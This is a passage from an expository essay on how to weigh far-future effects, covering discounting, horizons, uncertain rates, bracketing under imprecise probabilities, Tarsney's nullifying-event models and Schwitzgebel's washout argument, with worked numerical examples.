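The levee is better in both orders only if $\delta$ is above about 0.585, a rate of about 0.54% a year. Between 0.051 and 0.585, the better option depends on which century comes first. At 1% a year, for example, the reservoir scores 4.7 to the levee's 2.7 if the dry century is first, and the levee scores 7.4 to the reservoir's 2.4 if the wet one is. Below 0.051, the order no longer affects which option is better, but only because the later centuries count for so little that the fishing determines the result.

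### Stopping at a fixed year

Some evaluators count everything in full up to a horizon year and nothing after it. If the town's horizon falls between the two later centuries, the reservoir is ahead 11 to 0 if the dry century comes first, and the levee is ahead 20 to 1 if the wet century does. The town again cannot choose without knowing the order, even though both benefits are certain to arrive.

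People often defend a horizon by saying that nobody can forecast what happens after it. This justifies dropping an effect when the evaluator has no idea whether it will be good or bad, but not when only its date is unknown. With an average delay of 100 years, an official who stops counting after 50 years credits the store with 39% of its benefit, and one who stops after 100 years credits it with 63%, even though both have the same information.

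Hutter observes that every way of damping later rewards, including a gradual discount, introduces a time scale, and that this scale is as arbitrary as a fixed horizon unless something like a known survival rate determines it. He considers letting the horizon grow with the agent's age, and remarks that people seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived. He finds this approach appealing in practice but is uncomfortable building such a limit into the theory.

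Long horizons can also cause problems. In another of Hutter's examples, a worker earns $l$ days of holiday by working for $\sqrt{l}$ days without a break. If she has 110 days, she does best to work for 10 and rest for 100. If she has 10,100 days, she should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. So whether she should be resting on day 11 depends on how many days she has. If her time never ends, she always does better to put off the holiday a little longer, so she never takes it. This is as much a problem for someone who sums over an endless region as for someone who has to choose a horizon.

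### When the rate itself is unknown

Even an evaluator who accepts a constant discount rate may not know what it is. In the late 1990s the economist Martin Weitzman argued that she should average the discount factors (the weights that each possible rate gives an effect) rather than the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. An effect in 1,000 years has a weight of 1 at 0% and almost 0 at 2%, so its average weight is about 0.5. Using the average rate of 1% would instead give it a weight of 0.00005. The average weight depends more on the lowest possible rate as effects become more distant.

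An exponential prior makes the calculation simple. If the rate $r$ has an exponential distribution with mean $\theta$, the average weight at time $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{\theta} e^{-r/\theta} e^{-rt}\, dr = \frac{1}{1 + \theta t}.$$

With $\theta$ at 1%, an effect in 100 years has a weight of 0.50 and an effect in 1,000 years has a weight of 0.09. The weights over the first $H$ years add up to $\ln(1 + \theta H)/\theta$. For a billion years, the total is about 1,612 years, compared with 100 years for a known rate of 1%. About 43% of that total comes after the first million years, compared with practically none for a known rate of 1%.

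The total also grows slowly but without limit as the horizon moves further away. An evaluator who discounts to keep an endless sum finite loses that advantage if she has this kind of doubt about the rate.

The figure of 1,612 depends heavily on how likely she thinks very low rates are. If she is sure the rate is at least 0.5%, the weights can't add up to more than 200 years. If she gives a 10% probability to a rate of exactly zero, they add up to at least 100 million years over the same billion years. So in practice, the argument about the far future turns into one about how much probability to give a rate of zero.

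In *Preferences Between Continuous Streams of Events*, Harvey and Østerdal (2005) call weights like $1/(1 + \theta t)$ slow discounting functions, because they fall more slowly than exponential ones. Harvey and Østerdal suggest that analysts run an evaluation with both slow and exponential discounting and compare the results. Ramsey thought that only a constant rate was consistent with successive generations having the same preferences. Suppose we discount at a higher rate over the next fifty years than afterwards. We will use the lower rate to compare two dates more than fifty years away, but the people alive at the earlier date will use the higher rate and will want to undo our plan.

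Whether this happens with an unknown rate depends on what the rate measures. If it measures a yearly risk of extinction, people alive after 1,000 years will have learned that the risk is probably low, and their average estimate will have fallen from 1% to about 0.09%. If they discount accordingly, they will agree with the trade-offs we made between their time and later times. If the rate measures impatience, they learn nothing about it by surviving, so each generation starts again at 1% and Ramsey's conflict returns.

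### Comparisons that hold under any weights

Some choices come out the same whatever weights an evaluator uses. Ord found a class of them by generalising a result of the economist Charles Jones, who had compared the economic benefits of advanced AI with the risk that it causes human extinction. Let $u(t)$ be the well-being of a representative person at time $t$, $n(t)$ the number of people and $d(t)$ the discount factor. The value of the future is

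$$V = \int_0^\infty u(t)\, n(t)\, d(t)\, dt.$$

Suppose a risky technology would multiply well-being at every later time by $k$, but humanity survives its introduction only with probability $s$. If extinction has a value of zero, the expected value of taking the risk is $skV$, which is more than $V$ if $s$ is greater than $1/k$. The discount factor and the population size cancel out because they affect both sides equally. The result also holds if people face later risks of extinction that the choice doesn't alter, and it holds for any finite horizon, since that is one choice of $d(t)$.

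The formula implies that making life ten times better would be worth a 90% risk of extinction. Ord finds this a little disconcerting. He replies that a person dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but that this would be a bad deal if a nearby shop sold water for a dollar. There may be safer ways to get the same technology, such as developing it more slowly.

However, the discount rate matters again when delay is an option, as Ord acknowledges. Suppose that waiting ten years would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. At a discount rate of 1%, the whole future counts as much as 100 undiscounted years, so the reduction in risk is worth about one year, while the delay loses nearly ten. Without discounting, over a future of a million years, the same reduction is worth 10,000 years and the delay loses only ten.

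The result also requires the improvement to begin immediately. Suppose the technology doubles well-being, but only from 100 years after the risk. At a discount rate of 1% a year, humanity would need a 73% chance of survival to justify the risk, instead of 50%. With equal weights over a million years, the required chance stays very close to 50%. The seed store is even further from Ord's class, because it saves lives at one unknown date rather than scaling up the whole future. His result can settle some large choices about humanity's course, but not whether the official should build the store.

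### Long-run averages

Another way to avoid choosing a discount rate is to rank endless histories by their average value per period. The evaluator takes the limit of the average over the first $N$ periods as $N$ grows. The date of a benefit does not affect this limit, which can be finite even when the total is not.

The benefit makes no difference either. If the seed store saves two billion lives once, it adds two billion divided by $N$ to the average over $N$ centuries, which shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a study of decisions made step by step, explains that such an average depends on the infinitely long tail of rewards, whereas a discounted value also includes the early ones. Hutter points out that in simple environments, an agent can do anything for a finite number of steps and then act perfectly for ever, and its average will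 be the same as if it had acted perfectly from the start. An official who went by the average could let a famine run for a thousand years without lowering her score, as long as the world recovered afterwards.

This does not happen over a region of fixed length, because the average is the total divided by a constant and so ranks options in the same way as the total. Over an endless region, she could try to break the tie by adding up how far each history departs from its average, period by period. Hutter notes that this works in some simple environments. In general, though, the running sum may never converge, which is the same problem that led her to use averages.

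## Deciding only by effects that can be compared

Suppose a donor can either buy bed nets, which save one child from malaria, or grant a wish, which pleases another. If she discounts the future heavily enough, the effects on these two children outweigh everything that comes later, and she can choose. Kollin and colleagues object that the choice is hard because she cannot tell whether the nets help or harm the future, not because of when the later effects occur. In their view, she should decide by the effects she knows about, those on the two children, because her ignorance about the rest does not cancel the reasons she has.

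Bracketing is therefore an alternative to the rule of comparing expected totals, not a shortcut for estimating them. Someone who brackets can know that buying the nets might lower the total and still believe she ought to buy them.

### Two ways to bracket

Kollin and colleagues define two versions. In both, the evaluator compares expected sums over parts of the future region as well as over the whole. A comparison is determinate if no two distributions in her credal set favour different options.

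In *bottom-up bracketing*, she compares the two options at each location separately. She drops every location where the comparison is indeterminate, adds up each option's value over the rest, and compares the two sums.

In *top-down bracketing*, she finds every set of locations over which the comparison is determinate and which she cannot enlarge without making it indeterminate. These are the largest sets, though they may differ greatly in size. An option ranks above its rival if it does at least as well on all the largest sets and better on at least one. If the largest sets favour different options, she has no verdict.

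In the donation case, where summing gives no answer, Kollin and colleagues say that the comparison is indeterminate for the future and that both rules therefore ignore it. Only the effects on the two children then count, and they favor the nets by 10 to 1.

Their figures do not quite produce this result. The chance that resources run out is 0.3 with the wish and 0.3 to 0.8 with the nets, so the future is never better with the nets than with the wish. By their own definition that comparison is determinate, and neither rule drops the future. The case works if the nets might also make depletion less likely, as the story's mention of faster technological progress suggests, and a range from 0.1 to 0.8 would be enough.

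| Location | Nets | Wish | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Nets better |
| Child with a wish | 0 | 1 | Wish better |
| The future, with a range of 0.3 to 0.8 | −70 to 5 | 5 | Wish better |
| The future, with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 | −70 to 35 | 5 | Indeterminate |

With the wider range, a donor who follows either rule buys nets. A donor who follows the bottom-up rule drops the future and compares 10 with 1. A donor who follows the top-down rule finds that the two children form the only largest set that can be compared, since adding the future to either child or to both makes the comparison indeterminate.

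The correction matters beyond this example because a small change in the range can determine whether the rules give a verdict. If the range starts at 0.3, neither rule gives one, but if it starts at 0.29, both favour the nets. One complaint against single probabilities was that a small change in a number nobody can estimate would reverse the donor's choice. The edges of the credal set are no easier to estimate, so bracketing has a similar weakness.

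### When the timing is unknown

Both rules can handle a single benefit whose date is unknown. In any given century, the seed store may save many people or nobody, but it does not make that century worse. The comparison is therefore determinate in every century, so an official who follows the bottom-up rule leaves none out. She subtracts the cost of building from the total benefit and gets the same answer as someone who sums over the region.

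The two rules give different answers when an option may help or harm the same location, depending on unknown dates. Suppose the store costs 1 unit to build and saves 10 in the century of the blight, but attracts raiders who will do 2 units of harm in some other century. Each century might gain 10 or lose 2. If the official has no evidence about the dates, the comparison is indeterminate in every century, and under the bottom-up rule she ignores the effects in all ten centuries. That leaves only the building cost, so she rejects a store that is certain to add 7 units to the total. Under the top-down rule she builds it, because the comparison over the whole region is determinate.

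Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up rule for this reason. In the choice between a reservoir and a levee, the rule counts only the unit of fishing and so favours the reservoir, although the levee has the higher total whichever century is dry. An evaluator who follows the rule can therefore choose an option she knows is worse in every possible state of the world, which violates the principle of statewise dominance.

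The top-down rule avoids this when the evaluator compares two options. If the comparison over the whole region is determinate, the whole region is the only largest set, since no other set contains it. She then follows the regional total, and departs from summing only when it gives no verdict.

A simpler repair would be to follow the total when it is determinate and use the bottom-up rule otherwise. Kollin and colleagues find this inelegant, and their counterexample adds a fourth location to the reservoir case, a remote period in which either project might do enormous good or harm. This makes the total indeterminate, so the planner uses the bottom-up rule and builds the reservoir for the sake of the fishing. But she still knows that the levee does better over the two later centuries together, by 20 to 10. Under the top-down rule, she ignores only the remote period and builds the levee.

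Oddly, the top-down rule can favor one option when a decision is divided between planners and another when a single planner considers it whole. Suppose the reservoir provides a unit of fishing at two places, and the town splits the work between two planners. One considers the first fishery and the first later century, and the other considers the second of each. Each planner finds that her century is indeterminate, drops it, and prefers the reservoir. A single planner who considers all four locations prefers the levee, by 20 to 12. Kollin and colleagues accept this result because the two centuries give a strong reason for the levee only when someone considers them together. Officials who bracket should therefore not divide a decision among departments and then count the votes.

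Bracketing drops an effect if nobody can say whether it is good or bad, even if the effect is near-term. A remote benefit whose direction is clear keeps its full weight, whereas a discount factor would reduce it. Kollin and colleagues think that we are generally more clueless about the far future, and they conclude that bracketing favours projects with good near-term effects.

### Whether an indeterminate location gives no reason

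Bracketing rests on the idea that an indeterminate comparison provides no reason for either option. The philosopher Brian Hedden disputes this because an indeterminate comparison is not a tie. A small benefit to someone else would break a tie, but it need not settle an indeterminate comparison. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes the model of weighing reasons that they reject. This is fair, but they still need an argument for their own model, and they mainly argue that bracketing fits common sense in cases like the donor's.

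*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous essayist Impartial Partially (2026), offers a fuller defence, based on what each affected person could object to. Suppose the three locations in the reservoir case are people. The first is certain to be worse off with the levee, so she has a complaint against it. Given what the planner knows, the other two have no more reason to want one project than the other. If one person objects to the levee and nobody objects to the reservoir, an impartial planner should build the reservoir. On this view, the principle of statewise dominance has to be given up, because applying it means adding people's welfare together before considering what each of them has at stake.

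This argument is weaker when the locations are centuries rather than people, because centuries cannot have complaints. A planner who cares about the people in both later centuries has no obvious reason to assess each century alone. The conclusion is hard to accept even when the locations are people. The second and third persons know that one of them will gain 20 units from the levee and the other will lose 10, so they would ask for the levee if they could agree in advance to share the risk.

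DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, once raised a different doubt, which Impartial Partially quotes. He still cared about the effects he could not compare, and was unsure that bracketing gave him as strong a reason to act as he would have if those effects cancelled out. Impartial Partially answers with a case where the probabilities are known. An action saves a life, and in the long run it also does either enormous good or enormous harm, each with a probability of exactly one half. Most people who use expected value would save the life without feeling that the long-run gamble weakens their reason to do so. Impartial Partially asks why unknown probabilities should change this.

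Indeterminate effects and effects that cancel out can lead to different choices when we add a known benefit. Suppose that granting the wish would also give the future an extra 20 units for certain. If the other long-run effects cancelled out, the donor would grant the wish, because 20 units outweigh the nets' 9-unit lead on the children. If those effects are indeterminate, the extra 20 raises the value of the future under the wish from 5 to 25, which is still within the range of −70 to 35 under the nets. She therefore leaves the future out of her decision, as before, and buys nets, ignoring the 20 units even though she is certain of them. If the 20 units fell on a separate location, she would count them and grant the wish, so her choice depends on how finely she divides up the future.

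### Largest sets that disagree

The top-down rule gives no answer in the donation case with its original range of 0.3 to 0.8. The two children form one largest set, which favours the nets, while the child with a wish and the future form another, which favours the wish. Adding the missing location to either set makes the comparison indeterminate, so the donor cannot use a larger set to settle the conflict.

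The same thing can happen when each location is easy to judge. Suppose either a blight will strike inland or a flood will strike the coast, but not both, and the official has no idea which is more likely. A seed store would do 1 unit of good inland if the blight comes, and a sea wall would do 1 unit of good on the coast if the flood comes. The store is better for the inland region and the wall is better for the coast. If $p$ is the probability of the blight, the expected total is $p$ for the store and $1-p$ for the wall, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Under the bottom-up rule, she keeps both regions and cannot compare the sums. Under the top-down rule, each region is a largest set, and the two give opposite rankings.

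If most real choices are like this, bracketing will help no more than summing does. Impartial Partially adds that the top-down rule treats disagreement arbitrarily, since a set with one member can block a verdict that a set with almost every location supports. Kollin and colleagues allow that other ways of combining the sets may be reasonable, as long as they agree with every determinate comparison that the present rule makes. Going by the set with the most members looks unpromising if the locations are regions of spacetime, since an evaluator could make a century count ten times as much by dividing it into decades.

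### Cycles

Bracketing can rank one option above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Kollin and colleagues give an example with two locations, which can represent the present and one later century. The later century will be either dry or wet, and the probability that it is dry may be anything from 0 to 1.

| Project | Now | Later, if dry | Later, if wet |
|---|---|---|---|
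| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The next table shows the range of differences in expected value for each pair.

| Comparison | Now | Later | Both together | Preferred project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 1 | −18 to 8 | −17 to 9 | A |
| B minus C | 1 | −18 to 10 | −17 to 11 | B |
| C minus A | −2 | 8 to 10 | 6 to 8 | C |

In the first two rows the later century is indeterminate, so the evaluator drops it and decides by the present. In the third row C is better in the later century under every distribution, by enough to outweigh its disadvantage in the present. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This cycle arises because she drops the later century for some pairs but not others. The bottom-up and top-down rules both give the same cycle.

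Many philosophers think the meaning of "better than" prevents it from running in a circle. Kollin and colleagues reply that bracketing can be a theory of what to choose rather than of what is better. When A and B are the only options, a person may have most reason to choose A even if A is not the better outcome.

When all three projects are available, a rule that permits only unbeaten options would permit none of them. Kollin and colleagues suggest a weaker rule, which political scientists developed for majority votes in which every option loses to another. It excludes an option only if some rival beats it and everything it beats. C beats A, but A survives because it beats B and C does not. B and C survive for similar reasons. The rule does exclude a slightly worse copy of A, because A beats the copy and everything the copy beats.

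This rule always leaves something to choose, but it permits too much. The evaluator may choose A even though C has a higher total whether the later century is dry or wet, by 8 units in one case and 6 in the other. Kollin and colleagues rejected the bottom-up rule for recommending an option that does worse in every state, but here the top-down rule permits such an option. Someone who simply summed would exclude A and have to choose between B and C.

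### Value pumps

The classic objection to cyclic preferences is that a person who has them will give up value for nothing. Suppose the evaluator starts with A and can exchange it for A-minus, which is slightly worse at both locations. If she refuses, she can exchange A for B. If she refuses again, she can exchange A for C or keep it. The first exchange she accepts ends the series.

A careful planner reasons backwards from the last step, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. At the second step, refusing B would therefore leave her with C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B. At the first step, refusing A-minus would therefore leave her with B. She prefers A-minus to B, for the same reason that she prefers A to B, so she takes A-minus. She ends up with something worse in every respect than A, which she could have kept.

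Kollin and colleagues respond by changing how someone who brackets makes plans. She first uses expected totals, without bracketing, to discard every plan that at some step leads to a lower total than another acceptable plan she could still follow. She then brackets only among the plans that remain. She discards keeping A to the end and taking A-minus, because C has a higher total than either. The remaining plans are to take B at the second step or to wait for C. She decides between them by present effects and takes B.

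The first test draws on what the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz calls wise choice, which protects anyone with indeterminate comparisons, whether or not she brackets. Suppose a donor who goes by totals can grant an improved wish with a total of 10. She can't compare it with the nets, so she exchanges it for them. She can't compare the nets with the ordinary wish either, whose total is 6, so she exchanges again and ends up with a total 4 units lower than she started with. Under wise choice, she rules out this sequence at the start because the improved wish was available. She must sometimes take account of options she has passed up, but she never has to choose an option whose total is determinately lower than that of an available alternative.

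The first test rules out plans that give up value for nothing, so bracketing among the remaining plans cannot select them. The drawback is that the evaluator sometimes acts against her ranking of two options. She prefers A-minus to B when those are the only two, but takes B when she faces the full series of exchanges. Kollin and colleagues defend this by arguing that the total should take precedence wherever it ranks the options, which is also why they prefer the top-down rule.

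She could also use the same test when she makes only one choice. If A, B and C were all available, the test would remove A, since C has the higher total, and she would then choose B over C. This avoids the permissive result of the previous rule and seems a better account of single choices than the one Kollin and colleagues give.

### Learning more before choosing

An evaluator who sets aside what she does not know may also have too little reason to find out. Kollin and colleagues concede that their planning rule may not recommend gathering information even when it seems clear that one should. They give no example, but the donation case can serve as one.

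Suppose that with the nets, the chance that resources run out is either 0.1 or 0.8. The donor thinks the probability that it is 0.8 is between 5% and 95%. A study would tell her which figure is right, and she would then buy nets if it is 0.1 and grant the wish if it is 0.8. But waiting for the study would reduce the value of the nets to the child from 10 to 5, and if the chance is 0.1, it would also reduce the value of the future by 5 units.

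| Location | Study first, compared with nets at once |
|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | −9.75 to −5.25 |
| Child with a wish | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| The future | −1 to 71 |
| All three together | −6.2 to 62.2 |

The comparison for the future is indeterminate, because if the higher figure is unlikely enough, the loss from the delay slightly exceeds the value of the study. Under both rules, the donor ignores the future and considers only the two children, who do better overall if she buys nets at once. She must therefore skip a study that might be worth 62 units and could lose about 6 at most.

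Summing permits the study but doesn't require it, since the total is indeterminate, whereas bracketing forbids it. The donor who brackets so remains ignorant about the future, and will set it aside again next time. Kollin and colleagues suggest that another version of the theory might handle this better, and note that any version will avoid value pumps as long as it keeps the first test. Until someone develops such a version, bracketing is much more plausible for a single choice with fixed evidence than for a long series of choices in which the evaluator could learn.

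### Uncertainty between moral views

Kollin and colleagues suggest that a person could also bracket over things other than locations, such as the moral theories she thinks might be true. DiGiovanni has since developed this idea, which addresses a problem for anyone who gives some weight to several moral views and averages their verdicts.

Suppose a farmer wonders whether it would be wrong to poison his neighbour's well. He gives a weight of 0.9 to judging actions by their total consequences and 0.1 to common-sense morality. Poisoning the well scores −10 on common-sense morality. On total consequences, which include everything that follows from who lives and who dies, it might score anywhere from −100 to 100. The weighted average lies between −91 and 89, so the comparison with leaving the well alone is indeterminate. He seems free to poison the well, even though neither view recommends it.

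DiGiovanni solves this by treating each view as a location. Impartial Partially describes the rule as top-down. The farmer looks for the largest sets of views whose combined scores give a determinate comparison. Here the only such set is common-sense morality by itself, so he must leave the well alone. He reaches this result without giving less weight to total consequences. If several views remained, he would still weigh how much was at stake on each, so a grave wrong on one view could outweigh a small advantage on another.

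Impartial Partially argues that DiGiovanni should have used the bottom-up rule. Under the top-down rule, a view that cannot compare two options may still affect the result, if adding it to other views leaves the comparison determinate. This objection is stronger when the things being added are moral views than when they are centuries. The wet and dry centuries belong to the same history, and the levee's 20 units will arrive in one of them. Two rival moral theories may not both be true, and it is less clear that adding their scores is meaningful.

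The farmer also has to decide what counts as one view. Suppose he thinks both promises and total consequences matter. Keeping a promise scores 3 for the promise and anywhere from −5 to 5 for its consequences. If he treats these as a single view, its score runs from −2 to 8, and he sets the whole view aside, including the promise. If he treats them as two views, he sets aside only the consequences and keeps his word.

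## Whether effects last long enough for the total to matter

The size of the region matters to a decision only if the decision still makes a difference late in the region. If the seed store burns down in its fortieth year and nobody rebuilds it, an official who adds up outcomes over the next million years should give the store no more credit than one who adds them up over the next forty.

The fire is a nullifying event, but nullifying events can also be good. Suppose a neighbouring country opens its own seed store in year sixty and shares the seed freely. From then on, farmers can replant after a blight whether or not the official built a store.

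If nullifying events of both kinds occur at a constant rate of $r$ a year, they work like a constant risk of extinction, and a difference lasts at least $t$ years with probability $e^{-rt}$.

### Tarsney's model

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks how low this rate has to be before far-future effects should determine a choice. He imagines a philanthropist with a million dollars to spend. She can fund either health programmes in poor countries or research on pandemics that might wipe out humanity. The health programmes would save about 333 people and so provide 10,000 years of healthy life, a benefit counted here as 1 unit. Tarsney gives the research no credit for anything in the next thousand years, so it is the better option only if its later benefits exceed 1 unit.

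Tarsney first estimates how much the research raises the chance that humanity is still alive in a thousand years. He supposes that the chance would rise by one percentage point if everyone spent all their working hours until then on survival. A million dollars pays for 20,000 of those $10^{16}$ hours, so its share of the increase is $p = 2 \times 10^{-14}$, or one in 50 trillion. He chose this figure to be unfavorable to longtermism, and thinks the true value is almost certainly higher.

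He then values humanity's survival at $v_e$ = 600,000 units a year, assuming Earth continues to provide six billion years of healthy life every year.

Finally, he asks how long the difference lasts. A later catastrophe may kill the people who exist because of the research. Or, if humanity has died out, another intelligent species may evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere and fill the gap. Tarsney adds the rates of these two kinds of nullifying event to get $r$, which he assumes is constant. If people never leave the Solar System and can survive there for at most $t_f$ = 500 million years, the research is worth

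$$p\,v_e \int_0^{t_f} e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{p\,v_e}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r t_f}\right).$$

This is Tarsney's steady state model. Unless $r$ is very small, the bracket is close to 1 and the value is $p\,v_e/r$. The value falls to 1 unit when $r$ is about 0.000000012, so the research is better only if nullifying events are more than 83 million years apart on average. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding, since a new intelligent species might well evolve sooner.

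In his other model, people spread to other stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. The number of stars they have reached grows with the cube of time, so he calls it the cubic growth model. The research is then worth

$$p \int_0^{t_f} \left(v_e + v_s\, n(s(t - t_l))\right) e^{-rt}\,dt,$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of stars within $x$ light years of Earth, $s$ is the speed of settlement, $t_l$ is the time at which settlement begins and $v_s$ is the yearly value of each settled star. Tarsney assumes that an average star supports 300 million people, which makes $v_s$ 30,000 units. Settlement begins a thousand years from now, at the point where he starts counting, so $t_l$ is 0. The end date $t_f$ is now $10^{14}$ years away, when the last stars burn out. About 200 billion stars lie within 130,000 light years, in the Milky Way, and they are much sparser beyond it.

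The integral is easy to work out if we leave aside Earth and everything outside the galaxy. With $d$ = 0.000022 stars per cubic light year, $n(x)$ is $\frac{4}{3}\pi d x^3$, and the value of the research is

$$p\,v_s \times \frac{4}{3}\pi d s^3 \times \frac{6}{r^4} \approx \frac{3.3 \times 10^{-16}}{r^4}.$$

This equals 1 unit when $r$ is about 0.000135, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Halving the rate makes the research sixteen times as valuable, because the difference it makes lasts longer and reaches many more stars.

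| Rate of nullifying events per year | Average wait | Value if people stay in the Solar System | Value if they settle other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The gap between the two thresholds comes partly from Tarsney's very low value for $p$. If a million dollars bought a one-in-ten-billion chance of saving humanity, $p$ would be 5,000 times higher. The threshold without settlement would also rise 5,000-fold, to 0.00006, while the threshold with settlement would rise only about eightfold, to 0.0011. Whether the threshold without settlement is hopelessly low therefore depends partly on his estimate of what the money can do.

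### When the rate is unknown

Tarsney is reasonably confident that $r$ is below 1 in 100 a year, but he sees no clear reason to rule out rates so low that nullifying events practically never happen. An evaluator this unsure has to average over the possible rates, and the lowest rates dominate the average, as they do when a discount rate is unknown. They dominate even more in the cubic growth model, because the value there depends on the fourth power of the rate.

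He shows this with deliberately pessimistic probabilities. Suppose humanity has a one in a thousand chance of settling other stars if it survives the next thousand years, and that, if it does settle them, there is a one in a thousand chance that $r$ is one in a million or lower. The chance that both are true is one in a million, but in that case the research is worth at least 47 million units. Its expected value is therefore at least 47 units, even if it is almost worthless otherwise.

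Uncertainty about $r$ helps the longtermist's case much less if people will certainly stay in the Solar System. Even with no nullifying events for 500 million years, the research is worth only 6 units. On Tarsney's other figures, someone who rules out settlement would prefer the research only if she gave a probability of at least about one in six to a rate of practically zero. In this example, the prospect of settling other stars strengthens the longtermist's case more than uncertainty about the rate does. That prospect also makes her choice depend on a small chance of an enormous benefit, which some people regard as a reason to distrust expected value.

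### The washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that anything we can do now has only a negligible expected effect a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is about compounding probabilities. For a donation today to produce extra lives in a billion years, it has to start a chain of events that would not have happened without it, and each event has to be necessary for those extra lives. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking in any century, the chance that it holds for ten million centuries is less than one in $10^{1,000,000}$.

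A tiny probability can still matter if the benefit is large enough, so Schwitzgebel compares how fast the probability falls with how fast the benefit grows. Suppose a donation of 100,000 dollars has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra lives, and that each tenfold larger benefit is ten times less likely. Each size of benefit then adds one expected life, and if the largest possible benefit is $10^{50}$ lives, the total is 39 expected lives. Now suppose the chance of a trillion lives is one in ten quadrillion, and each tenfold larger benefit is twenty times less likely. The total then stays below one five-thousandth of an expected life, however large the benefits get.

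He thinks the second set of numbers is closer to the truth. A voter in an election with ten million voters has perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance of casting the deciding vote. One in a trillion is only 100,000 times smaller, and far more can go wrong in a billion years than that difference allows for. He also considers a more hopeful case, in which humanity has a 1% chance of almost eliminating the danger of extinction by surviving the next 10,000 years. Even if the chain then has only a 1% chance of breaking in each million years, its chance of lasting the full billion is about 0.004%.

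But this hopeful case is better for the longtermist than Schwitzgebel suggests. A 1% risk per million years is about one in 100 million a year. At that rate, Tarsney's research grant is worth 450 billion units if people settle other stars. Multiplying that by 1% for the chance that this safe period ever arrives, and by roughly another 1% for the share of the value that comes after the first billion years, still leaves about 45 million times the value of the health programmes. Tarsney's star counts are rough over such distances, but they would have to be too high by a factor of tens of millions to change the conclusion. To call the effect negligible, Schwitzgebel has to reject the settlement of space, or at least the growth in value that Tarsney expects from it.

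Schwitzgebel's preferred odds are much worse. He suggests that an action may need a thousand one-in-ten chances to succeed, perhaps one every million years. The probability that all of them succeed over a billion years is $10^{-1000}$, which is too small for any plausible number of stars to offset. But those odds are equivalent to a failure rate of only about 2.3 in a million a year. At that rate, the grant would be worth roughly 7 million units in the cubic growth model, nearly all of it from the first few million years.

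The washout argument therefore limits how far ahead an evaluator should look, but at most rates the limit is a long way off. Schwitzgebel accepts something like this, putting the date after which we should ignore effects somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now. He supports much of what longtermists recommend because it would probably help people over the next several hundred years. Tarsney thinks there is some reason to care about thousands or millions of years rather than billions. Their positions differ less from each other than from one that assumes a rate like 50% a century. At that rate, the grant is worth about two millionths as much as the health programmes, whether or not anyone reaches another star.

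### States that last

Longtermists usually reply to the objection that effects wash out by pointing to states that are hard to leave. Greaves and MacAskill consider early human extinction and "non-extinction persistent states", such as a lasting form of world government. Most effects fade because later people undo them or would have brought them about anyway. If humanity dies out, nobody is left to undo it, so an action that slightly lowers the chance of extinction this century seems to make a permanent difference.

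This reply is only half right, because extinction is permanent but a humanity that avoids it now may still go extinct later. In an essay quoted in *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022), Schwitzgebel suggested that many future generations will face an extinction risk of perhaps 1% a century, and argued that humanity could not survive that for a million years. His conclusion follows, since the chance of surviving 10,000 such centuries is about 2 in $10^{44}$. At that risk, if humanity avoids extinction now, it can expect to last about another 10,000 years, which is a large benefit but far less than a million years. An evaluator who is certain of the 1% should count no more than this. If she gives even a small probability to a much lower risk, most of the expected benefit comes from that possibility.

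Tarsney therefore requires both the better state and the worse state it replaces to be ones that the world tends to stay in. A constitution that prevents tyranny does little for the year 5000 if it lapses after a century, or if the tyranny would have collapsed by then anyway.

Greaves and MacAskill note that a typical mammal species in our position would have over 200,000 years left, which is a rough guide to how long we might survive. If that is our average remaining time and nothing replaces us, $r$ is about 5 in a million a year. Tarsney's grant is then worth about 500,000 units with settlement and about 0.002 without it. The 200,000-year estimate could easily be too optimistic, because the record of other mammals doesn't reflect the risks of nuclear war or engineered diseases.

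Changes to institutions and values look less durable than extinction. Tarsney expects a higher rate of nullifying events for them, because later generations can reverse a reform, or adopt it themselves if we fail to. But the philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have lasting effects on the course of the future, even apart from extinction. Forethought's summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists several ways this could happen, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space, and the creation of beings who do not die. For example, if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely.

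He also describes a "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who can expect to hold power for a century could use that century to find ways of holding it for a thousand years. The rate of nullifying events would then keep falling, so assuming a constant $r$ would badly underestimate how long their rule lasts.

MacAskill says he is not very confident that such events will occur, and some of his mechanisms could have the opposite effect. Beings who can change their own minds at will might abandon their founders' values sooner than we would. Schwitzgebel says that a system too rigid to change may also be too rigid to survive an unforeseen danger, and he doubts that we could bind creative and intelligent descendants to our values forever. The rulers in MacAskill's argument would have tools that no earlier government had, so past empires provide little evidence for or against the claim that their rule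 would last.

### What the past can show

For more ordinary causes, economists have looked for effects that lasted centuries. They test whether differences between places in the distant past predict differences between those places today. Well-known studies link medieval pogroms in German towns to support for the Nazis, the slave trade to present poverty in Africa, and colonial boundaries to poverty in Peru. If these findings are right, some differences have lasted through centuries of war, migration and changes of government.

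The statistical evidence looked very strong. A $t$ statistic is the size of an estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance might have shifted the estimate. Researchers normally treat a value above about 2 as significant, and these studies often report 4 or 5.

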